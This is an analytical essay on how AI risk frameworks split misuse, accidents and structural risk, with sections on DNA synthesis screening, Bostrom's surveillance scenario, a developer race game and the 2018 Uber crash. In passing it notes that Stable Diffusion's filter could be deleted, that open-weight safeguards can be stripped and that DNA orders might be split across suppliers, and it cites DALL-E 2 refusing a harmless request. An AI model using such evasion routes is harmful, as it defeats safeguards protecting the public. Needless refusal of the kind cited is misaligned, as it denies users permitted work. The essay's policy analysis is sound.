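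Shah and colleagues largely accept this. They expect that AI could give more people the expertise to cause severe harm, help them avoid detection, and disrupt defenses that took years to develop. It could also make attackers less dependent on accomplices: one person can use a car as a weapon today, and might be able to use a fleet of them in the future. Their trust in institutions therefore applies to the world before such AI, and they want developers to make up for the lost protection. A developer would test whether its model has dangerous capabilities and, if so, train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, restrict access and guard the model against theft.

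Google DeepMind's definition of misuse also makes the developer central, since misuse has to go against the developer's intent. Suppose a government commissions an AI system to find and persecute dissidents, and the developer willingly builds it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call this misuse, because people are using AI unethically. Under the Google DeepMind definition it is not misuse, because the user and developer want the same thing. It also doesn't fit the structural area, which covers harms that nobody intends. The omission is natural for a company planning its own safeguards, and Google DeepMind does not claim that its four areas are exhaustive. But a government that borrowed the scheme would need to add the case of a malicious developer, whom only an outside institution can stop.

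Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can do much to prevent misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. An attacker who wants to break into a company can have an AI system collect public information about its employees and then write a persuasive email to one of them. Each task is harmless by itself, and a marketing department might ask for the same email. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defenses to be downstream, where an attack would do its damage. Filters, safer browsers and operating systems, and staff training would defend against fraudulent emails, and controls at the point where an attacker tries to buy materials would defend against biological weapons.

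Someone has to run those controls, and the American policy on DNA screening shows how easily a government can leave some customers out. Narayanan and Kapoor note the long-standing argument that governments massively underinvest in protection against pandemics and other civilizational risks, and hope that AI will add urgency. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is blunter about the United States. Resilience, their term for the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, requires Congress to legislate and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to warn schools, hospitals and power companies in time. Their argument calls for a government capable of these tasks, but they concede that the federal government is not known for competence at them, and blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure.

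Each side gives a good reason to doubt the protection the other prefers. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards at one company achieve little if an attacker can switch to a less secure system, so all leading developers have to adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan think this protection will not last long, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only months. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot recall such models after release, that users can more easily remove their safeguards, and that nobody can monitor what happens on a private computer. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if hospitals and DNA suppliers used it to prepare, but that depends on the competence that Kapoor and Narayanan find lacking.

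Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. They describe layers of safeguards that will probably fail to prevent some incidents, after which society has to absorb the damage and recover. They also warn that risks may take different forms in different countries, partly because institutions differ. Their scheme comes closer than the others to acknowledging that one category can have several governance baselines.

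### Who makes developers careful

A category for accidents can include or exclude those caused by careless developers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe require only that the AI system behave in an unintended way, so a reckless company can have an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, defines accidents more narrowly, as happening even though developers mean well and follow reasonable safety practices. The survey's own example suggests that this condition is hard to meet. It cites the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people, but Shah and colleagues mention the same disaster as a case in which senior managers did not take their subordinates' concerns seriously enough.

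The online post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that careless developers fit neither category. According to the post, reckless and negligent deployment should be expected by default, absent regulation, from any technology that can do great harm to outsiders. Calling the result an accident would absolve people who should have known better, but calling it misuse would also be wrong, because they did not set out to do harm. In ordinary speech, people often call a car crash an accident and still blame the driver, so the word need not absolve anyone. But a policymaker would still need to know whether the driver was drunk, which can't be learned from the category "accident".

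Shah and colleagues cite ordinary safety practice as a reason to set mistakes aside. They argue that testing and similar precautions have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for mistakes by AI. Where attackers are a threat, defenses built to withstand them should also stop honest mistakes. They admit that the record is good partly because they set a high threshold for severe harm, which a fatal car crash, for instance, does not meet.

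They say the argument holds as long as people continue to apply these practices to AI, but they do not say who will make sure that happens. In dangerous industries, inspectors, courts and insurers have often helped do this. They cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought economic benefits and no loss of safety, to show that the costs of regulation can exceed its benefits. But that reform deregulated fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety. The example is therefore some evidence that good practice and enforcement go together, but it doesn't show that good practice survives without enforcement.

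Their remedies for the remaining danger also need an enforcer. One is that AI systems could "simply be banned" from situations where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic. A company can easily do this with its own products, but keeping AI out of the nuclear forces of rival states is not simple, although Shah and colleagues note that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shah and colleagues recognize military applications as an exception to their optimism, because competition could lead states to deploy AI despite the risks. The other exception is research in which an AI system develops a harmful technology without realizing the danger, much like Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability.

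Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. To enforce it, they rely on market forces, which they expect to provide enough incentive in many cases, and on safety regulation to fill the gaps. They see races in which companies cut corners as an old and solvable problem. Such races happened in American meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation because companies could leave workers and customers to bear the harm from poor safety. The races ended once inspections or liability made companies responsible for that harm.

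Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its license and fell behind. They compare only four companies, too few to show that safety is generally a commercial advantage, but the example does show that a regulator able to revoke a license can make it one. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so their optimism about regulators seems to depend on whether anyone can prove what caused the harm.

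The historical remedies were also slow. In the early decades of the automobile, hardly anyone thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility. Regulating only after accidents can be tolerable when each accident is small, but Shah and colleagues reject this approach for severe harms because even the first may be too much. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI spreads slowly through high-stakes work, which gives regulators time. Their case for normal regulation therefore depends on a forecast about adoption as well as a judgment about institutions.

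Narayanan and Kapoor see no obvious reason for countries to race to neglect safety, because a country that regulates badly will mostly suffer the accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable for a faulty medical device but weaker for accidents that spread. Even nuclear power is an imperfect example, since fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 reached much of Europe. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different dynamics. This leaves out the setting in which the lack of any authority above states matters most, so the rest of the world looks easier to govern.

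### From a perspective to a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to ask structural questions about every risk, but the later schemes mostly treat structure as a separate category alongside misuse and accidents. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because a developer can do much less about them, and because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. This division of labor makes sense, since a laboratory can retrain its model but cannot create an international inspectorate. Shah and colleagues also describe governance as at least as important as their technical work.

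Shah and colleagues' fuller account of structural risks adds that the causes take long enough to develop that "in principle there is plenty of time" to counteract them. That time helps only if somebody has the authority to act, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe doubted at the international level. The claim is also in tension with Shah and colleagues' view that AI could plausibly automate research and so speed up its own development, leaving "very little calendar time" to notice and react to problems. If progress accelerates like that, changes in the balance of power or in who makes decisions might happen quickly too.

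Bengio and colleagues divide the structural view differently. They count AI's effects on workers and on human autonomy as systemic risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated competitive pressure on developers as the other half of the structural view, but Bengio and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on risk management, as an institutional challenge. They report that the pace of development can lead companies to put speed before safety and makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern. Most risk management remains voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

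Discussing governance apart from the risk categories can leave readers with a remedy but not the reasons to doubt it. A reader who consults only the category of mistakes in the Google DeepMind scheme learns that ordinary safety practice should suffice. The warning that an incautious developer might race ahead with no regard for safety appears in a separate passage on governance. Both passages are accurate, but a policymaker needs to read them together, because whether ordinary practice suffices depends on how often developers disregard safety.

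The table lists the institutions each scheme relies on. "Partly" means that the text names an enforcer for one kind of risk and only implies one for the other.

| Scheme | Who catches misuse | Who enforces safety | Does the text say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident and misuse views, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe them | Whoever can restrict technology and punish culprits | Whoever can make engineers take care | No, the remedies imply it |
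| Structural view of Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Institutions that states would have to strengthen or create | Legislatures, agencies and courts at home, often short of resources and competence, and no authority above states | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | Developers, with police, law and intelligence services behind them | Unnamed, though they expect ordinary safety practice to continue | Partly, for misuse |
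| Bengio and colleagues | Developers' safeguards and society's defenses, some of which will fail | Mostly companies themselves, with legal duties in a few jurisdictions | Yes, but outside the risk categories |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Email filters, suppliers of biological materials and other downstream defenders | Developers and deployers under market pressure, with regulators for each sector | Yes, with military AI excluded |

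## Misuse under weak and strong policing

Almost all of these schemes classify using AI to plan a massacre as misuse. A Type-1 vulnerability in Bostrom's typology consists of the same kind of crime, but there are so many crimes, or each does so much damage, that civilization does not survive. Bostrom derives it from four quantities: how easy the act is, how much damage one act does, how many people can carry it out, and how many of those people belong to the "apocalyptic residual", who cannot be deterred.

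The more damage one act does, the less easy it has to be. Bostrom compares three imaginary technologies to show this:

| Scenario | What one attack takes | Damage from one attack | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | One person with glass, metal and a battery | A city | Yes |
| "Moderately easy nukes" | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | Part of a city, from a bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
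| "Moderately easy bio-doom" | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | Billions of deaths | Yes |

With easy nukes, one person probably could not devastate civilization, because they would struggle to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities before the police noticed. But hundreds of people could destroy one city each without knowing one another. Bostrom thinks this almost follows from the law of large numbers. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity, so among billions of people there would be many attackers.

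With moderately easy nukes, which take five people a year to build, most cities would probably escape, although a wealthy terrorist group would become much more dangerous. Moderately easy bio-doom takes the same team and time, but Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years, because a single release of the pathogen is enough. He notes that both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons. The two scenarios differ only in the damage per attack. The policing a society needs also depends on the technology, since the police have much more to notice when five people work for a year than when one person works for an afternoon.

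Most criminal justice relies on deterrence, which works on some of these attackers, such as extortionists, who want to be alive and free to spend the ransom. The threat of prison doesn't deter someone who expects or hopes to die in the attack. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. Arresting an attacker after a pathogen has been released is too late, so the police have to stop the attacker beforehand.

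### Ten attackers and one attacker

A hypothetical calculation illustrates how interception affects both the danger and its category. Suppose ten million people are able to make a pathogen and one in a million of them is willing, so ten people will try. Assume also that the attempts are independent, that any attempt the police miss succeeds, and that one success is a catastrophe.

| People who try | Share of attempts the police stop | Chance of at least one success | Chance with one person removed |
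|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 65% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

In the second row, each of the ten attackers has a 90 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Stopping nine attacks in ten would be very good policing by ordinary standards, but a catastrophe is still more likely than not.

The table is relevant to the *single-agent test*, the test of whether changing one person's or one system's behavior would have substantially reduced the chance of harm. The result depends on when someone applies the test. A planner who applies it before any attack compares the last two columns. With ten willing attackers, removing one never cuts the risk by more than about a tenth, however good the police are. Removing an attacker ends the risk only when no one else is willing to attack.

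After an attack, an investigator knows that one attacker got through and wants to know whether at least one of the other nine would have caused the catastrophe anyway. Without police, one of them certainly would have. The chance is 61 percent if police intercept 90 percent of attackers, and less than 1 percent if they intercept 99.9 percent. The investigator can reasonably blame one culprit in the last case, but would have to blame the country if it had no police. The test concerns what *would have* reduced the harm, so it fits the investigator better than the planner. On that reading, stronger policing can change the classification from a weakness of society to one person's misuse, even if the ten people and the technology stay the same.

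A planner can still learn from the table that interception reduces the risk, but that attackers remain interchangeable until there are fewer of them. A licensing rule that cut the number of people capable of an attack from ten million to one million would leave about one willing attacker, and stopping that person would then greatly reduce the risk.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If all ten attackers copy the same method, and there is a 90 percent chance that the police know how to detect it, then either all ten fail or all ten succeed. The chance of at least one success falls from 65 percent to 10 percent, but removing one attacker no longer lowers it. For easy nukes, where devastation takes hundreds of successes, attackers who succeed together are especially dangerous. Bostrom also expects one attack to inspire others, because once one city had been destroyed, everyone would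 know it was possible.

Bostrom sets such a high standard for preventive policing because there could be so many attackers. If everyone on Earth were able to make the pathogen, one willing person in a million would mean 8,000 attackers. To keep the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. With easy nukes, police who stopped 99 percent of 8,000 bombers would let about 80 through, which would be terrible but might not devastate civilization. The same police would almost certainly fail to prevent a catastrophe if the 8,000 attackers had the pathogen instead.

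### Models with and without a gatekeeper

AI could change several of these numbers, most obviously the number of people able to do harm. If only 10,000 experts could make a pathogen, and one person in a million were willing, there would be about a 1 percent chance that any of them was willing. If an AI system gave ten million people that skill, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.01 to 10. Nobody has shown that current systems do this, but Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

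*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides the path from an AI system to a harm into stages, which it calls the "Misuse Chain". Someone acquires the necessary capabilities, from AI and elsewhere, and carries out the misuse. The misuse causes harm, and society responds. Governments and companies can intervene at any stage, but the early stages are more important when a single success would be catastrophic, because punishing the culprit afterwards does little good.

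A company that hosts a model on its own computers can refuse requests, check users against lists of known offenders, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Anderljung and Hazell point out that all these measures may require users to reach the model through the company's interface, without having its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, users who had the weights could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

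The single-agent test covers systems as well as people, so a gatekeeper changes its result. If all ten attackers need help from the same hosted model, removing one attacker barely helps the planner, but changing the model's behavior could stop all ten. If several companies host equally capable models, every company would have to make the change. If the attackers have downloaded the weights, each has a copy on a private computer, and no company can change how those copies behave.

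Gatekeepers also inconvenience innocent people. Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between preventing harm and obstructing legitimate work the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They found that the image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. The tradeoff is severe when attackers are very rare. A filter that wrongly blocked one in a thousand of ten million users would turn away 10,000 innocent people to stop ten attackers. That is surely justified to prevent the release of a pathogen that could kill billions, but it would be hard to justify to prevent an embarrassing picture.

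*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a safety policy when the developer no longer controls the model. Two Chinese organizations, the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, adapted it from an earlier framework. Many of the earlier framework's safeguards assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a model. Once one skilled person has removed the safeguards from a published model, they can share the altered version with many others, so far more people may be able to misuse the model than to alter it.

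Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers act on weaker signs of danger before releasing a model's weights than before hosting it. They note that a change in a model's surroundings, including regulation and oversight, can significantly alter its risk even if its capabilities stay the same. This comes close to stating a governance baseline. A developer that used the same capability limit for both kinds of release would be assuming that someone still controlled access to the model after its weights were released.

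However, publishing weights does not immediately let everyone use the best models. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models still need substantial computing power and expertise, so well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that cloud providers could also screen people who rent computing power by extending the checks they already make on customers. This protection lasts only while a dangerous model is too large to run on hardware that people own. Open weights also help defenders, who can adapt a model to find weaknesses in their own networks without depending on a foreign company.

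### DNA screening as a control outside the model

An attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials. Anderljung and Hazell observe that designing a new toxin is a problem only if somebody can also produce and distribute it. Much of the export control regime connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore restricts chemicals rather than information about them. DNA synthesis screening does something similar for pathogens. A supplier can stop an order without knowing which AI system the customer consulted, so screening works even against someone who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards.

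US policy on nucleic acid screening developed slowly. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private companies then took the first steps against misuse. Hopkins recounts that in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. The government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice". In 2024, it finally made the use of suppliers that screen a condition of federal research funding.

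The 2024 rules were due to take effect in stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers would first have screened sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, then, from October 2026, those of 50 or more. In May 2025, before most of this had taken effect, President Trump ordered the rules replaced within 90 days. His order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens.

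The White House issued the replacement in November 2026, 15 months late. It still covers only buyers with federal funding, but it is stricter within that limit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening services. Previously, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

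As of late November 2026, no federal law required every American supplier to screen. A future administration can revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could provide a firmer basis, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants them combined into one law covering every supplier. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for compulsory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups have reason to support a law, since it would bind the DNA companies' competitors that save money by not screening and give AI companies a second line of defense that they do not have to run.

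Biologists have given the new policy a qualified welcome, according to comments collected by *Science* and relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker might evade the length limit by splitting an order among suppliers. The second stage of the 2024 rules would have required suppliers to look for split orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only to new benchtop synthesizers, so the machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse, and that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

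Screening would leave large gaps even if it met the field's own targets. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applied to the suppliers that screen, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face about a 72 percent chance of detection. If ten attackers did this, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one obtained the DNA. The risk of an attack would be lower, because that person would still have to turn the DNA into a working pathogen, which is a serious obstacle.

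An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid detection entirely, so Joshua and colleagues also want companies and governments to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. Reporting is just as important. An attacker whose order is merely refused can try other suppliers until one accepts, but if suppliers also alert the police, each new attempt risks arrest.

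Attackers can also look abroad for weaker screening. An international screening standard, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024, but according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, no country has to adopt it, and some have no explicit rules at all. Bostrom saw the same weakness in security checks on staff who handle dangerous pathogens, since bad actors could "shop around" for a country with laxer rules. He suggested that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. The American policy is milder, leaving the machines on sale but requiring new ones to refuse unauthorized jobs.

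Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. In Bostrom's terms, these measures reduce the damage from one attack rather than the number of attackers. They may be the better investment if even very good police are likely to miss one attacker in ten.

### Policing strong enough to stop almost everyone

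Bostrom imagines a surveillance system that near-perfect interception might require, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing all directions. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive, and if they detect suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" watches the scene and can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Citizens may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

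Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. At that price, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not predict when the price might fall that far. He thinks the monitoring might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Cost may be a smaller problem than distinguishing attackers from everyone else. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have to examine 800,000 false alarms a day. Bostrom mentions a variant in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each anonymous recording and vote on whether to investigate. At that rate, this would require up to 80 million viewers a day. He also acknowledges that interception depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether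 they differ from behavior that society wants to permit.

Frightened people might accept much cruder methods. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With 8,000 plotters in the world, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Gentler versions would make only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear the tags, or would keep people under slight suspicion away from dangerous equipment. Whether these would be enough depends on how many attackers give any warning sign.

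The system would also need to cover almost every country. If 1 percent of the world's people, about 80 million, lived outside it and one in a million of them were an attacker, there would be 80 attackers. Bostrom therefore regards a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, as comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. This conclusion follows if a single attack could kill billions and no vaccine or other defense were available, though many readers will find it the least attractive consequence of his argument.

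Surveillance of this kind would make attacks by individuals much rarer, but it would also give the people who run it enormous power. Bostrom mentions that it could protect despots from rebellion and allow an intolerant majority to impose its views on everyone. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. He leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work. They would have to survive a change of government, even to one that wanted to remove them.

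In two endnotes, Bostrom considers whether stronger policing or global governance could make civilization more vulnerable. He accepts in note 47 that either might in theory raise the total danger. For instance, leaders with powerful surveillance might be more or less prone to foolish decisions that increase Type-0 vulnerabilities.

Note 48 describes a special case of Type-2a, in which the powerful actors are governments that together reach the threshold of devastation by killing their own people. Today, mass killing would usually harm the ruler who ordered it by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy. An AI police force that could suppress any resistance would remove the fear of revolt, and robots that replaced human workers would remove much of the economic loss.

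Bostrom adds that the same technologies would often weaken the ruler's motive. A ruler with an invincible police force would not need to kill opponents to stay in power, and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living for a small share of national income. This is reassuring about rulers who want power or wealth, but much less so about those who hate part of the population, as the perpetrators of many past genocides did.

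The residual that worries Bostrom among ordinary citizens could also exist among heads of government. If it included one person in a million, it would be very unlikely to include any of the roughly 200 heads of government, but they are not a random sample. Replacing a murderous ruler might save millions of people, which would make that ruler's crimes look like misuse under the single-agent test. But if the killing served the ruler's interests, a successor with the same police and the same robots would face the same temptation. The country's police could not arrest either ruler, because the ruler would command them.

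## Accidents with and without coordination between rivals

Rivals can cause a catastrophe that none of them wants if each takes a risk because it fears another will take it first. Most people would call the result an accident. An enforceable agreement might have prevented it if the rivals knew about the risk and each was willing to stop if the others did. If they all thought the risk was tiny, an agreement would have given them no reason to stop. Bostrom classifies disasters that an agreement could have prevented separately from disasters caused by ignorance, and illustrates the difference with the example of a nuclear test.

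### A bomb that might ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was helping to develop the American atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion would produce a temperature never before reached on Earth. He worried that it might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, notified his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first test, in July 1945, confirmed this. Bostrom notes that the scientists' written account still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

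In a later calculation, made before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists underestimated the yield of a new thermonuclear bomb, predicting 6 megatons, or at most 8. They assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute. But lithium-7 contributed even more, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

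Bostrom combines the two episodes in a scenario he names "Castle Bravissimo". If a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the scientists had overlooked this as easily as they overlooked lithium-7, life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

Bostrom considers this an imperfect example of a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology carries a hidden danger. To explain why, he imagines that careful calculations had shown a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 percent risk. They might have gone ahead to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

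Bostrom classes this version, in which nobody wants to ignite the atmosphere, as Type-2a, together with the nuclear first strike, because in both cases powerful actors have an incentive to do something that could devastate civilization. The only difference is that here the devastation is a matter of chance. He describes it as a "risk externality", a risk that someone imposes on others. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck, where coordination would not have stopped the actors.

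The real history makes the 1 percent version harder to classify. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and Bostrom mentions that many scientists who had justified their work by the German threat continued after the surrender. If they had tested the bomb in July despite a known 1 percent risk, their reason could not have been fear of a German bomb, although it might have been the war with Japan. Bostrom also cites an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler and that this may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb. Germany may therefore have been more cautious than the Americans assumed, in which case reliable information about its program might have done as much good as a treaty.

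A 1 percent risk is also far below the "extremely likely" devastation in the vulnerable world hypothesis, but small risks add up, as in Hanson's argument about world government. A hundred independent risks of this size would together carry a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. Rivals who cannot stop each other from taking the first risk will probably have the same trouble with the next.

Bostrom's cleaner example of Type-0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists who have analyzed this possibility put its probability at practically zero, so if it happened, the most likely explanation would be a hidden flaw in their analysis, like the one before Castle Bravo. He admits that poor coordination could contribute even here, so accidents caused by bad luck alone may be rare. Officials who fund particle accelerators may care more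 about scientific curiosity than the taxpayers do, and countries compete for prestige.

Bostrom suggests in a note that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could create a real probabilistic Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks.

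### A game between two developers

A simple game with invented numbers shows when such a race leads to a coordination failure. Two developers can each launch a powerful AI system now or wait for better safety research. The prize is worth 1. If both launch, each has half a chance of winning it, and if only one launches, the other gets nothing. Whether one or both launch, a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone occurs with probability *r*. If both wait, the research removes the danger, but the delay reduces each developer's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.48.

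A developer that launches alone can expect 1 − *r*, and two that launch together can expect (1 − *r*)/2 each. If *r* is 20 percent, these values are 0.8 and 0.4.

| | Second developer launches | Second developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer launches** | 0.40 each | 0.80 for the first, 0 for the second |
| **First developer waits** | 0 for the first, 0.80 for the second | 0.48 each |

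If the second developer launches, the first gets 0.40 by launching and nothing by waiting. If the second waits, the first gets 0.80 by launching and 0.48 by waiting. Launching is better in both cases, and the same is true for the second developer. Both therefore launch and expect 0.40, although each would expect 0.48 if both waited.

The same thing happens whenever both developers know that *r* is between 4 and 52 percent. A developer does better by launching against a rival that waits if 1 − *r* is more than 0.48, which means that *r* is below 52 percent. Both developers prefer waiting together if (1 − *r*)/2 is less than 0.48, which means that *r* is above 4 percent. Between these limits, each launches although both would prefer that neither did, and any disaster that follows is a coordination failure.

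When the risk of disaster is above 52 percent, neither developer wants to launch if the other waits. But a developer that waits alone still gains nothing, so each will launch if it expects the other to. Developers who trust each other can therefore wait without anyone enforcing an agreement, while those who don't may launch even though disaster is likely. Below 4 percent, even developers bound by an agreement would launch.

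Suppose both developers believe *r* is 1 percent when it is really 30 percent. Under a binding agreement, they would compare 0.495 for launching together with 0.48 for waiting, and choose to launch. If a disaster followed, it would be Type-0, because coordination would not have stopped the launch. This table shows what they would do with and without the correct figure, and with and without an agreement.

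| | Both believe *r* is 1% | Both know *r* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | Launch | Launch |
| **Binding agreement** | Launch | Wait |

If a safety researcher discovered the true risk and told both developers, the disaster would change from Type-0 to Type-2a, but it would still happen without an agreement. A treaty alone wouldn't prevent it either, as long as the developers were mistaken about the risk. This supports Bostrom's remark that risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. In this game, a cautious developer that waits alone also loses the prize and leaves *r* unchanged.

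Some of the numbers depend on whether the risks are independent. Whether the bomb can ignite the atmosphere does not depend on who explodes it, but two AI systems might fail independently. If each launch carried an independent risk, two launches would be more dangerous than one, and both developers would prefer waiting together once the risk per launch exceeded about 2 percent.

The game also assumes that neither developer values its rival's success. If each valued the other's success half as much as its own, waiting together would be worth 0.72 to each, and a developer would launch against a waiting rival only if *r* was below 28 percent. Bostrom makes a similar point about the nuclear first strike, which would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

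Poor coordination can also cause a disaster without any rivalry. Suppose that five developers care only about safety, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If any of them can launch it alone, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will. If a launch requires majority agreement, the chance falls to 6 percent. Bostrom calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which many well-meaning actors can each act alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. A launch that the majority would have rejected is a coordination failure, while one that the majority wrongly approved would be closer to Type-0.

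### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

Within a country, a regulator can change such a game by penalizing developers that launch. If *r* is 20 percent, a guaranteed penalty worth more than 0.40 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that reducing accidents requires changes of this kind as well as better technology. Their main example is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

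On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not correctly predict her path. The system's design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

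Uber's automated driving system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid violent maneuvers after false alarms, Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. By then it was too late to avoid the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour when it struck and killed the woman.

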